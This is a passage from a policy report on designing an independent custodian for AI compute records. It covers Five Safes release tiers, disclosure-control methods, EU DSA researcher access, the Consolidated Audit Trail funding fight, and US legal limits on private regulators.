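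The aviation systems have a narrow purpose, offer contributors something in return, and have no power to punish anyone. These features probably helped them last, but two systems from one industry with the same funder are not much evidence. Airlines also have an unusually strong common interest in safety, because one company's crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. AI developers may come to feel the same way about a serious accident, but they do not yet treat a competitor's training run as a shared safety problem.

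NCMEC passes the reports it receives to the police, but it has lasted because platforms are required to send them. A compute custodian would probably need mandatory reporting too, since few providers would volunteer records on their best customers in exchange for an industry average.

The custodian could still leave fines and prosecutions to the regulator and keep its purpose narrow, for instance by collecting records only on very large training runs. It might also run a separate voluntary channel on the NASA model, through which a provider's engineers could report a stolen administrator password or a customer who seemed to be splitting a run. Different staff would have to handle the voluntary and compulsory reports, because engineers would stop using the voluntary channel if they saw its reports used in enforcement cases.

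## Release rules: the Five Safes and tiered access applied to compute records

A custodian must sometimes tell a regulator who trained a model, so removing names, as NASA and MITRE do with aviation data, would not be enough. The custodian would need release rules that give different users different amounts of detail. Statistics offices have long experience with such rules, and many use a framework called the Five Safes.

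### Five questions about one record

The UK's Office for National Statistics developed the framework in 2003 for a laboratory where academics could study confidential data. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016), in *Five Safes*, explain how it divides a decision about access into five questions:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: will the users handle the data properly?
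- Safe data: could someone identify a person or company from the data itself?
- Safe settings: does the place where people use the data prevent misuse?
- Safe outputs: could the published results give away a secret?

In the Five Safes, "safe" is a matter of degree. A data holder can be less strict on one question if it is stricter on another, so it answers the five questions separately and then judges the combination.

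Suppose an economist wants to study how efficiently companies use rented chips, and the data includes the invented record of 20,000 chips, 90 days and 40% utilisation. The project is probably appropriate, since the public could learn something from it. A rival's project to estimate the customer's spending would be inappropriate. Desai and colleagues advise judging a project's purpose without considering the laboratory's security, because good security does not make a bad purpose acceptable. By that reasoning, the custodian should refuse an intelligence agency that wanted to map the engineers' working hours, even if the agency's computers were perfectly secure.

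The economist's reputation is a poor guide to whether she can be trusted with the records. Desai and colleagues report a strong perception among data professionals that senior researchers are, if anything, less trustworthy than junior ones. Most misuse by academics comes from mistakes, and the next largest share from people who ignore rules they find inconvenient. For compute records, the custodian should also ask about outside income, because a professor who advises a cloud company has a reason to use what she sees for that company's benefit.

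The data itself is the hardest part. Statisticians sometimes require each record to share its identifying features with at least k − 1 others, a standard called k-anonymity. If only one customer rented 20,000 chips for 90 days that year, k is 1. The custodian could replace the chip count with "10,000 or more" and the dates with the year. If eight customers fit the broader description, k rises to 8, and the economist still has the 40% figure she needs.

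She would work on the custodian's computers and take nothing away until someone had checked her results. Even averages would need checking, because if one of the eight customers used most of the chip-hours, an average weighted by chip-hours would be close to that customer's own figure.

The Five Safes suit requests from economists better than requests from regulators. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes the framework as a tool for statistical releases, which are meant to describe a population and not the particular companies or people in the data. A regulator that asks who trained a model wants to identify one company. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) likewise covers only research and says that operational uses raise different problems. The custodian can therefore borrow most of its rules for researchers from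 statistics offices, but its rules for releasing names have to come from law.

### Four tiers

Green and Ritchie compare three ways of releasing the same dataset. When a statistics office puts data on the internet, it has no control over who uses it or why, so all the protection has to come from removing detail. When researchers work in a secure laboratory, the office can leave almost everything except names in the data, because it controls the project, the people, the setting and the results. In the middle option, licensed users download a file to their own machines. A compute custodian should probably not offer this option, because so few companies rent chips on this scale that a file detailed enough to be useful would identify some of them.

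The table shows one way to set up the tiers. It assumes that the law requires extra duties above 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Fields | Conditions | Who approves | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public totals | Chip-hours and operations per quarter; number of runs in broad size bands | No figure that exposes one company; a delay of three months | The custodian's statisticians | The tables and a list of withheld figures |
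| Vetted researchers | Chip type, size band, year and utilisation, under random codes | Training; no income from providers, AI developers or security agencies; work only on the custodian's machines | An access panel | The researcher, question, code and decision, all public |
| Regulator | Total, chip count, dates, utilisation and provider, under a case number; name and owner if the run exceeds 10^26 operations | A written purpose within the regulator's legal powers; no passing on | Staff for standard reports, an outside reviewer for anything else | The legal basis, fields and number of customers, with a public summary |
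| Court-ordered identity | Name and owner for smaller runs; payment details; login records | A judge's order that lists the customer and the fields | The judge; two staff members then check the reply | A full entry for the overseer; a public entry without the customer's name |

The hypothetical customer used about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, so the regulator would see its run under a case number. If the regulator doubted the 40% utilisation figure, it could ask for a re-check without learning the customer's name. The custodian would have to combine split runs before applying the threshold.

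Security agencies have no access tier of their own. They can read the public totals but need an order for anything more. This will seem too strict to an agency with a legitimate reason to study trends, but the agency could suggest extra tables for the custodian to publish for everyone.

### From filing to release

Suppose a trade regulator receives a tip that a company under sanctions is behind the run. The regulator files a request for the customer's name, owner, payment details and full login history, and states its purpose and legal basis. The custodian's software rejects any request that does not list the fields sought. A lawyer drawn at random from an outside pool reads the request within three working days.

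The lawyer agrees that the regulator has good grounds to seek the name, owner and payment details, but refuses the login history, explaining in writing that ownership records would answer the question about sanctions. The regulator still needs a judge's order for the records the lawyer approved, so it asks the judge to overrule the refusal at the same hearing. It reasonably argues that front companies often have clean ownership papers and that the logins would show where the engineers really are. The judge orders the custodian to release the name, the owner, the payment details and the country of each login, but not the addresses or times.

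Normally the customer would now get 14 days' notice so it could challenge the order before the release. Here the regulator persuades the judge that the customer might move its money, and the judge delays the notice for 60 days. Somebody has to represent the customer in the meantime, and the custodian is a weak choice if it wants to stay on good terms with the regulator. The court could appoint a lawyer instead.

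Before the custodian sends the reply, a program compares its fields with those in the order, and a second employee looks for anything the program might miss, such as a hidden column in a spreadsheet. The custodian then logs the release. After 60 days the customer learns what the regulator received and can sue if it was too much.

An emergency request has to skip most of this process. Suppose police find that software on rented chips is attacking a hospital network, and they want to know that night whether the same customer has machines with other providers. Only the custodian could answer quickly, because each provider knows only about its own customers. Two of the custodian's senior employees could release only the names of the other providers. A judge would review the decision within three days, and the custodian would publish the result.

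The review matters because agencies can claim emergencies that do not exist, as the FBI did in many of its letters to phone companies. If the judge finds that there was no emergency, the police can delete the data, but they will still remember what they learned from it. Desai and colleagues observe that researchers take the loss of access much more seriously than threats of prosecution, and they know of no statistics office that has carried out such a threat. Agencies may also take the loss of access more seriously. A statute could suspend the requesting office's right to make emergency requests after a false claim, although legislators might be reluctant to suspend it for long.

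### How a total exposes a company

Even publishing only totals, seemingly the safest tier, can reveal a good deal in a market with few companies. Suppose four providers hold a million chips between them and the custodian publishes that total. Each provider can subtract its own chips to get an upper limit on how many the largest of the other three holds.

| Reader | Chips it holds | Upper limit for the largest provider | Error |
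|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | 260,000 | 740,000 | 5.7% |
| Third provider | 25,000 | 975,000 | 39% |
| Fourth provider | 15,000 | 985,000 | 41% |
| Outsider | 0 | 1,000,000 | 43% |

The largest provider really has 700,000 chips. Its closest competitor can work this out to within 5.7%, because only the 40,000 chips of the two small providers stand in the way. Statistics offices often guard against this with a percentage rule. They withhold a total if

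total − largest − second largest < p% × largest.

With p set at 10, the two small providers would need at least 70,000 chips between them. They have 40,000, so the custodian has to withhold the total. A rule that only counted contributors might have allowed its release, since four companies can be enough to meet the minimum. The calculation also assumes that providers don't share their figures with each other. If the second and third did, they could estimate the largest provider's count to within about 2%.

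Withholding one number is often not enough to keep it secret. Suppose the four providers operate in the north of a country, and the custodian withholds the northern figure but publishes 400,000 chips for the east, 600,000 for the south and two million for the whole country. Anyone can work out the northern figure by subtraction. The custodian therefore has to hide a second number, such as the eastern one, even though it is harmless in itself. Statisticians call this secondary suppression. Readers then know only that the north and east together have 1.4 million chips. But a separate table by chip type might let them work out the eastern figure, so the custodian has to check all its tables together, including those from earlier quarters.

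Secondary suppression removes only a few cells from a big table when the industry is large. In cloud computing, the same few companies dominate most regions and chip types, so many cells would fail the percentage rule, and the custodian would have to withhold another cell for each one that failed. It might be able to publish only a national total, or nothing at all.

The custodian could instead add random noise to the total. Differential privacy adds enough noise that the published figure would look much the same whether or not any one contributor was in the data. If the largest provider accounts for 700,000 of one million chips, hiding its whole contribution at a common setting (ε = 1) would take noise with a standard deviation of about 990,000 chips (1.4 × 700,000), which would make the total meaningless. Hiding differences of up to 10% in that provider's figure would take a standard deviation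 of only about 99,000, so the published total would typically be within about 10% of the truth. However, if the custodian added fresh noise to an unchanged figure every quarter, readers could average out the noise.

The custodian could also publish broad ranges, wait longer before publishing, or ask the largest provider for permission. Legislators might decide that the number of chips a company owns does not deserve this much secrecy. That number is much less sensitive than a customer's login history, and the suppression rule mostly protects the company from its competitors. Providers could also exploit the choice of p. If they persuaded the custodian to raise it from 10 to 50, many more figures would be suppressed for what looked like a technical reason. Statistics offices often keep p secret because knowing it helps people narrow their estimates, so a compute custodian's overseer should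 know the number and approve any change.

### Secure laboratories and OpenSAFELY

Statistics offices have used these methods for more than 20 years. In a typical secure laboratory, an approved researcher analyses detailed records on an isolated system, and staff check every table before it leaves. Desai and colleagues describe two ways of checking. Under fixed rules, staff might block any table in which a cell covers fewer than ten people or companies. Under the principles-based approach, such limits are a starting point, and trained staff can release a table that breaks them or block one that meets them.

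Desai and colleagues prefer the second approach for research. They cite a finding that the first laboratory to use it served more researchers than comparable European systems, at about a tenth of the operating cost. They also consider accidental breaches through published results almost non-existent. They helped develop these systems, so they are well informed but hardly neutral, and no count of breaches would include a researcher who quietly memorised a figure.

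A dishonest researcher can memorize very little of a country's census, but the most valuable facts about an AI developer may be just a name, a date and a number of chips. A secure room offers little protection for facts that are so easy to remember, which is a reason to keep them out of the researchers' tier entirely.

Access can also be slow. *ReLEAF* (2026) cites waiting times of 8 to 15 months at three British providers of health data. Researchers in a study across several European countries could expect to wait about six months for permission and another six for delivery. A compute custodian that took as long would release data about chips that AI companies had already begun to replace.

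OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' medical records, avoids some of this by sending the code to the data. OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access* says the platform follows the Five Safes. Researchers write their programs using made-up records with the same structure as the real ones. The platform then runs the programs where the real records are stored, and researchers see only summary results, which staff check before release. A public website lists the jobs that have run. OpenSAFELY opened in 2020, and its first major study covered more than 17 million adults and nearly 11,000 deaths linked to Covid-19, so the method works on a large scale.

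A platform that runs researchers' programs for them and publishes a list of their queries would suit compute records well. An economist could write her program using invented customer records, and the custodian could run it on the real ones without showing them to her. Anyone could read the public list and notice, for example, that one consultancy had submitted 40 queries about large training runs in a month. The list is less useful against an insider, because it covers only queries made through the platform. An administrator with direct access to the database could still copy a record without leaving an entry.

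### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a newer test of release rules, in a setting where the companies that hold the data would often prefer not to share it. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services as a search engine in August 2026.

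Article 40 has two tiers. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator, which then orders the company to provide it. The conditions resemble the Five Safes. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the data must be necessary and proportionate to a study of risks to society, and researchers must publish their results free of charge.

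The route to internal data opened in October 2025. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an application that they and a colleague submitted on the first day, to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator refused it on five of the seven criteria. The team had failed even to prove that they were academic researchers, although they worked full time at two Dutch universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and now regard an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

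Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had approved none, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). The system therefore released no data in its first ten and a half months, and presumably had no breaches.

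A company could still contest a request after it is approved. In Ireland, it can appeal in court, ask for changes to the request and go through mediation before it hands over anything, according to a briefing by the law firm Matheson, reposted on Mondaq. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions" and that researchers fear having to specify data too precisely to find risks nobody has thought of yet.

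Access to public data has been faster but uneven. A German project that tracks applications counted 46, of which 20 succeeded and 14 failed, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. TikTok approved 11 of 13, while X rejected 11 of 23. Snurblog puts X's rejections at about three quarters, perhaps because it leaves out undecided applications. Researchers report their own results to the tracker, so these numbers are approximate. The law does not clearly define "publicly accessible data", and *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) finds that platforms therefore keep some discretion over which posts and accounts researchers can retrieve. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, partly over researchers' access to data.

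The difference between TikTok and X is some evidence for an outside gatekeeper, since two companies under the same law gave researchers very different chances of access. The empty record of the internal-data route shows what an outside gatekeeper can get wrong. Most large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so one regulator handles nearly all the work. A compute custodian would also be the only source of access to its records, and should at least let applicants supply a missing translation without starting again. It could prepare one standard dataset for approved researchers, so its panel would not have to design a new one for each project.

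An unused research tier would also make the custodian easier to capture, because outsiders would have little chance of noticing errors like the one in Facebook's data. A timid custodian could easily be strict with researchers but generous to security agencies, because a refused academic might criticise it publicly, whereas a refused agency may have allies in the government that sets its budget. The overseer should compare refusal rates for the two groups, and the reasons behind them.

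### Vague standards

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts reject the Five Safes altogether. In *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) they argue that it offers no objective standard of safety, so an organisation can adopt it and declare almost anything safe. They also argue that strength on one question does not make up for weakness on another, and compare the framework to a house of cards, in which one failure can bring down the rest. A dishonest researcher can describe a false project, photograph the screen of a remote computer and publish results that nobody checked.

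Green and Ritchie call this criticism a straw man because it treats "safe" as an absolute state, while the framework uses it as a scale. They agree that organisations can apply the framework badly, and they consider one British government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless, but they blame the implementation. They also defend the lack of numerical risk estimates. Any estimate of the risk that someone identifies a company depends on guesses about what an attacker already knows, how much time they have and what other data will come out later, so a precise figure would give false confidence.

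The reply is convincing about numbers but less so about discretion, at least for a custodian that powerful organisations will put under pressure. A statistician who bends a rule to release a harmless table is doing what Desai and colleagues recommend. If the same flexibility applied to requests from security agencies, an employee who wanted to please one could find a reason for almost any release. The custodian could use principles for researchers' results and fixed lists of fields for agencies. The fixed lists would sometimes deny an agency a field it had good reason to see, and the agency would have to go back to the judge.

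Culnane and colleagues also object, with good reason, that a data holder often assesses the risk only once, before release, although the risk can grow later. A table of training runs by size that identifies nobody in March might identify a company in May, when that company announces how much compute its new model used. The custodian cannot withdraw a published table, so it should use broader size bands than seem necessary at the time of release.

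Putting the purpose first would also make the framework firmer. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’*, suggest treating the project as the main question and the other safes largely as ways to implement the answer. For compute records, this would stop an agency from using excellent security to make up for a weak purpose. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, in *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*, calls the framework a huge success but still recommends a review.

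### An honest gatekeeper

The five questions all concern someone else's use of the data, not the organisation that answers them. Bailie and Gong point out that a Five Safes assessment is a self-assessment that takes the data holder's identity and legitimacy as given. They also note that it leaves out the earlier step in which an intermediary receives data from another body. A compute provider might send a custodian a false utilisation figure at that step.

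Desai and colleagues come closest to an answer when they say that data owners should also count as "safe people". But they mean that owners should listen to researchers and work with them, which would not stop a custodian from secretly helping an intelligence agency. The Australian Computer Society has proposed extra safes, including one for organisations that follow agreed procedures, but Green and Ritchie think the existing questions already cover this. A sixth question would not help much anyway if the custodian answered that one about itself too.

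A national statistics office has a legal mandate and depends on people's willingness to answer its surveys. A new compute custodian would have no comparable history, and the companies that report to it could not withdraw if they stopped trusting it.

### Keys, enclaves and public logs

Technical measures can reduce what a dishonest custodian is able to do. One is to encrypt the most sensitive fields, such as login records, and divide the key among several holders so that no single one can read them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. Choose a curve that has the value 7 at zero, such as

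f(x) = 7 + 2x + x².

One holder then gets the curve's value at 1, which is 10, another gets the value at 2, which is 15, and so on for five holders. Any three holders can work out the whole curve and therefore the key, but two can't, because for any value of the key, some curve of this kind passes through their two points. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which too few values reveal nothing about the key.

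The five holders might be the custodian, a court, a university, a privacy regulator and an association of compute customers. If an agency had a 10% chance of improperly persuading each one, and the chances were independent, it would persuade three or more less than 1% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since one secret order could reach all five holders if they were in the same country. If three holders lost their shares, nobody could read the records again, even with a valid order. Each customer's records should also have a separate key, or an order about one customer would open the records of all the others.

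A secure enclave is the isolated hardware behind the "confidential computing" that cloud companies already sell. The chip signs a statement containing a hash of the program inside, so a provider can confirm which program is running before it sends any records. The program could add up each owner's operations across providers, report totals above 10^26 to the regulator and reject all other queries. The custodian's employees could then match the parts of a training run split across providers without being able to browse the records.

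Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial enclaves, in some cases with cheap equipment attached to the server's memory. The custodian is unusually well placed to try this because the machine is in its own building, so a second organisation should share control of the room. An agency could also ask for a change to the program, so several parties should have to sign each update after outside engineers have read the code.

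A public log makes it harder to change the custodian's history secretly. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who saved yesterday's final hash can detect the change. Chrome and other web browsers already use similar public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. An entry about a secret order could show only the date, the tier and a hash of the order, and the custodian would have to reveal the order itself when the secrecy ended. Some secrecy orders might forbid even this limited entry unless the statute allowed it.

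A log can't show a release that nobody entered in it, so the three measures work better together. The key holders' software could withhold each share until the order appeared in the log, and the enclave could require three shares to decrypt a record. An agency that had captured the custodian's director would then still need two other key holders to cooperate, and would leave a public trace.

These measures would do little against industry capture. Encryption protects false utilisation figures as well as true ones, and a custodian can keep a perfect log without ever asking for meter readings. The measures also cover only the custodian's copy of the records. Providers would still have the originals, and an agency might find it easier to request the records from them.

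## Who would pay for a custodian and who would oversee it

Independent key holders, secure rooms and outside reviewers all cost money, and whoever provides the money may threaten to withdraw it. A cloud company can move its business to a more lenient auditor, and a government can cut the grant of a custodian that refused its request.

### Five ways to pay

Suppose a clearinghouse for compute records needs $60 million a year, and the law makes providers share the cost in proportion to the chip-hours they sell. A provider with 40% of the market would pay $24 million. If the providers together keep five million chips busy around the clock, they sell 43.8 billion chip-hours a year, so the levy is about 0.14 cents per chip-hour. The invented customer with 20,000 chips would pay about $59,000 extra on a bill of $86 million if its provider passed on the whole levy.

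If a company is legally required to pay a levy that supplies $24 million of a custodian's $60 million budget, the custodian loses no income by rejecting the company's utilisation figures. If the custodian instead relies on client fees, a smaller provider might pay it $6 million a year under a contract that either side can end. That provider supplies only 10% of the budget but has more influence, because it can take its money elsewhere. A department that gives a yearly grant of $12 million also has more influence than the largest levy payer.

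If a levy funds the custodian, much of the power belongs to the agency that approves its budget, even if that agency contributes nothing. The SEC, for example, doesn't fund the PCAOB but cut its budget in 2026.

| Model | What a provider can withhold | What government can withhold | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client fees | Its whole fee, by changing auditor | Little, unless it also grants a licence | Arthur Andersen and Enron |
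| Member dues | Its dues, if it can leave; its vote for the budget | Little directly | The Consolidated Audit Trail, although its members cannot leave |
| Compulsory levy | Nothing lawfully, but it can sue | Whatever the approving agency cuts | The PCAOB |
| Annual grants | Nothing | The whole grant | NCMEC, for most of its income |
| Endowment | Nothing, once the donor has paid | Nothing, once the donor has paid | None among the bodies described so far |

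A levy based on chip-hours gives providers a new reason to under-report. If the provider with 40% of the market hid a tenth of its chip-hours, its share of the levy would fall to 37.5% and it would save $1.5 million. Its competitors would pay that $1.5 million instead, so they would have a reason to want strict checks.

An endowment gives the most independence, but at a spending rate of 4% a year the custodian would need a starting fund of $1.5 billion. The most likely donors are AI companies and people who became rich from them, and they could set conditions before giving. An endowment is also poorly suited to rising costs. A levy fixed by statute for several years, with a reserve large enough to get the custodian through a lawsuit, is probably the best of the five funding options.

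### The fight over the Consolidated Audit Trail

Firms in the American stock market have fought over such a levy for years. In May 2010 share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, and regulators took months to reconstruct what had happened. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build a single database of orders for shares and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). A trader can spread orders over many brokers and exchanges, none of which sees the whole pattern, so the CAT does for trading roughly what a compute clearinghouse would do for split training runs.

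The exchanges own the CAT jointly with FINRA, a private nonprofit that regulates American brokers. A FINRA subsidiary runs it, having replaced a contractor that fell behind schedule. The owners reported that it was fully working in July 2024.

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, according to its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. The budget was more than four times the estimate and the data more than ten times what was planned, so the main problem was the amount of data rather than the price of handling each record.

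A compute custodian could repeat this mistake. Taking one reading per second from each of five million chips would produce about 158 trillion readings a year, slightly more than the number of records the CAT received in 2024. A yearly file of usage totals for 500 large training runs would fit on a laptop. The custodian should collect telemetry only for large or suspicious runs, and a regulator that wants more should have to justify the cost in public.

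Nobody involved in the CAT had a strong reason to control costs. The SEC decided what the database had to contain but did not pay for it. Each exchange had one vote on the governing committee, even if the same company owned several exchanges. FINRA complained that four groups held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers, who were expected to pay much of the cost, had only an advisory committee. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled that securities law did not allow outsiders to vote on committees of this kind.

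In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that split the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail database equally among the exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers. But it also let the exchanges pass their third on to the brokers. The Eleventh Circuit struck the plan down in July 2025, noting that the original plan had expected exchanges and brokers to share the costs. According to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*, the court delayed the effect of its ruling for 60 days so that the SEC could redo its economic analysis. The ruling left the database in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

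The exchanges kept the CAT running with reserves they had collected under the plan the court had rejected. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, objected, but the SEC found nothing in the ruling that forbade it. The statute governing a compute custodian should state clearly whether the custodian may spend its reserve during a legal challenge. Otherwise, a provider that cannot withhold payment might sue and leave the custodian nearly as short of money.

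The SEC approved a replacement plan in March 2026. It keeps the three-way split and stops exchanges from charging brokers directly for their own third, although the exchanges may still recover the money through other fees. The brokers' charges end in March 2028. Citadel and a brokers' group challenged the new plan within days, according to the American Securities Association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*. The *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supports their challenge.

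Cutting the CAT's costs has worked better than trying to divide them. The CAT's owners and the SEC relaxed deadlines and storage rules, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. A further change in March 2026 added a spending cap and allowed data more than three years old to be deleted, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

### Names out, government in

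The original design would have put investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the same system as their trades. The SEC dropped the social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, and the names and addresses of Americans in February 2025. In January 2026 it also dropped those of foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete the personal data they already held.

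Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers, because the CAT gives each customer a code. To learn who the customer is, they have to ask a broker. A compute custodian could similarly hold a code for each customer's ultimate owner and leave the names with the providers. It could then add up the compute used in a training run split across providers, but only if the providers gave the same owner the same code, which is difficult when the customer uses subsidiaries.

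Removing the names did not end the privacy dispute. In April 2024 two investors and a think tank sued the SEC in Texas. *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026), a press release from their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance, argues that Congress never authorised the CAT and that it violates investors' constitutional rights. The SEC asked to pause the case in June 2025 while it reconsidered the database, according to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*. The judge later extended the pause to July 2026, when the plaintiffs asked him to end the delays. After more than two years, the court had therefore not ruled on whether such a database is constitutional.

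On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chose, and Congress would pay through the SEC's budget. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe among the supporters of funding by Congress, and gives January 25, 2027 as the deadline for comments. The SEC's chairman had warned in August that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026).

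SIFMA, the brokers' main trade group, also wanted this. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* proposes that the agency pay for the database through its congressional budget request. SIFMA's members may not save as much as they hope, because the law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on the exchanges, which pass them on to brokers and investors. The industry could still end up paying, but Congress would decide the amount each year.

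This is a discouraging precedent for an independent custodian, because the companies that paid for a privately owned database became so frustrated with its costs that they asked the government to take it. The SEC always had access to the data, so the loss of independence is smaller than it sounds. But a compute custodian that ended the same way would give the government records it was set up to hold independently. Government custody also has risks. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reports that critics of the database seized on an investigation into leaked SEC case files.

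### How much power a private body may have

American constitutional law also limits how independent a custodian can be. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission made the final decision. Under the resulting rule, called the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help regulate an industry only if a government agency supervises it and can overrule it.

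*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied this to a levy. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in poor and rural areas, and a private nonprofit estimates how much the fund needs. The Supreme Court upheld the system by six votes to three because Congress had limited the charge to what was sufficient for stated purposes, and because the nonprofit only advised the Federal Communications Commission, which set the rate. A compute custodian could calculate its own levy, but an agency would have to adopt it. The statute should therefore specify what the levy must pay for, so that the agency cannot underfund the custodian.

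Punishing companies is harder for a private body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had tried to expel a broker under a fast-track procedure. Expulsion would have put the broker out of business before the SEC could review the decision. The D.C. Circuit held that this probably broke the rule against handing government power to private bodies. It let FINRA continue its hearing but barred it from expelling the broker before the SEC could review the case. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. A custodian that could revoke a provider's licence would probably face the same objection.

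Congress has sometimes responded to such objections by increasing government control. After an appeals court ruled against the private authority that regulates American horse racing, Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission power to rewrite the authority's rules. Congress could similarly let an agency rewrite a compute custodian's rules for releasing records.

When the Supreme Court decided *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the SEC could dismiss PCAOB members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC members only for cause as well. The Court held, by five votes to four, that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board. It struck down the board members' protection but let the PCAOB keep operating.

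*Trump v. Slaughter* put the remaining layer of protection in doubt. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC member, without citing any of the grounds the statute requires. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect in September while it considered the case, and most justices seemed sympathetic to the president at the hearing in December. The founders of a custodian should plan for a president who can replace the leaders of whatever agency oversees it. This might strengthen the case for protecting the custodian's own board, because only one layer of protection would then separate the board from the president.

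These cases are a reason to give a custodian few powers. If it only collects, checks and releases records under fixed rules, while a regulator issues the fines, it has a better chance of keeping a board that the government does not control. The drawback is that it must rely on the regulator to punish a provider that sends false figures.

### Boards, inspectors and closure

If the custodian's board members exercise significant government power, the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint them, so other bodies, such as a customers' association, could only suggest names. If the board has no such power, it could have seven members, with two chosen by a trade regulator and the rest by universities, customers and privacy groups. Single six-year terms would spare members from worrying about reappointment. Neither cloud companies nor security agencies should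 have a vote, but cloud companies should have a right to be heard.

Cooling-off periods should cover moves to both providers and security agencies. For one year after they leave, American law already bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they recently supervised. The evidence on nursing home inspectors is a reason to keep such bans narrow, since a broad ban would put off good engineers. The custodian could limit the ban to people who decide which records to check or release, and pay them while it lasts. If ten of them left each year, paying each a year's salary of $400,000 would cost $4 million, or about 7% of the example budget.

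Someone outside the custodian also has to inspect it. In the United States, this might be the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The inspector would only report findings, so it would not need power over the custodian. It could test utilisation figures and compare releases of records with the orders that authorised them. For releases to security agencies, an inspector with a security clearance should see each request as it arrives, as SWIFT's overseers did.

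An overseer can also stop working for lack of members. In January 2025 the president dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. The SEC has had only two members, both Republicans, since October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026). The custodian's statute should name a second inspector who takes over if the first cannot act.

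The custodian should publish how many requests each agency made, how many the custodian refused and how many customers the releases covered. Current US rules let companies report national security orders only in bands at least 100 orders wide. A phone company's band gives some idea of the scale, but a compute custodian might receive 15 such orders a year, and the public would learn almost nothing from "0 to 99". Congress would have to let the custodian publish exact counts, perhaps after a delay.

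The rules for closure matter most when the custodian is short of money. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' DNA data was among the assets sold to a nonprofit led by the company's founder. A compute custodian's charter should state that the records are not its property and that no creditor or buyer can acquire them. A reserve of $30 million, half a year's budget in the example, would pay for an orderly closure.

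A named successor could take over the release log and the records of recent large runs, while the custodian deleted login histories and anything else that no court had ordered it to keep. The custodian should also delete that material before any government takeover. A later Congress could repeal that requirement, but it would have to do so openly.

### The three designs compared

The ratings below are judgements about each design in its usual form, before the founders add the safeguards above.

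| Design | Risk of industry capture | Risk of agency capture |
|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | **High** if the provider chooses and pays it, because a strict firm can lose the client. Random assignment and a levy would lower the risk to moderate, since few firms have the skills and many also sell services to cloud companies. | **Low to moderate.** It sees one provider at a time and need not keep customers' names, but it may want government contracts or depend on a licence. |
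| Clearinghouse | **Moderate.** Providers cannot leave or stop paying a levy, and it can compare their reports. It still relies on them for data and for staff who understand it. | **High.** It holds everyone's records in one place, and the law that makes reporting compulsory is likely to give government influence over its budget and board. |
| Data trust | **Moderate to high.** Trustees are better placed to control releases than to check technical figures, and beneficiaries who are large AI developers may prefer weak checks. | **Low to moderate.** Trustees owe duties to customers who can sue them, but they must obey a valid order, and a customer who never learns of a release cannot sue over it. |
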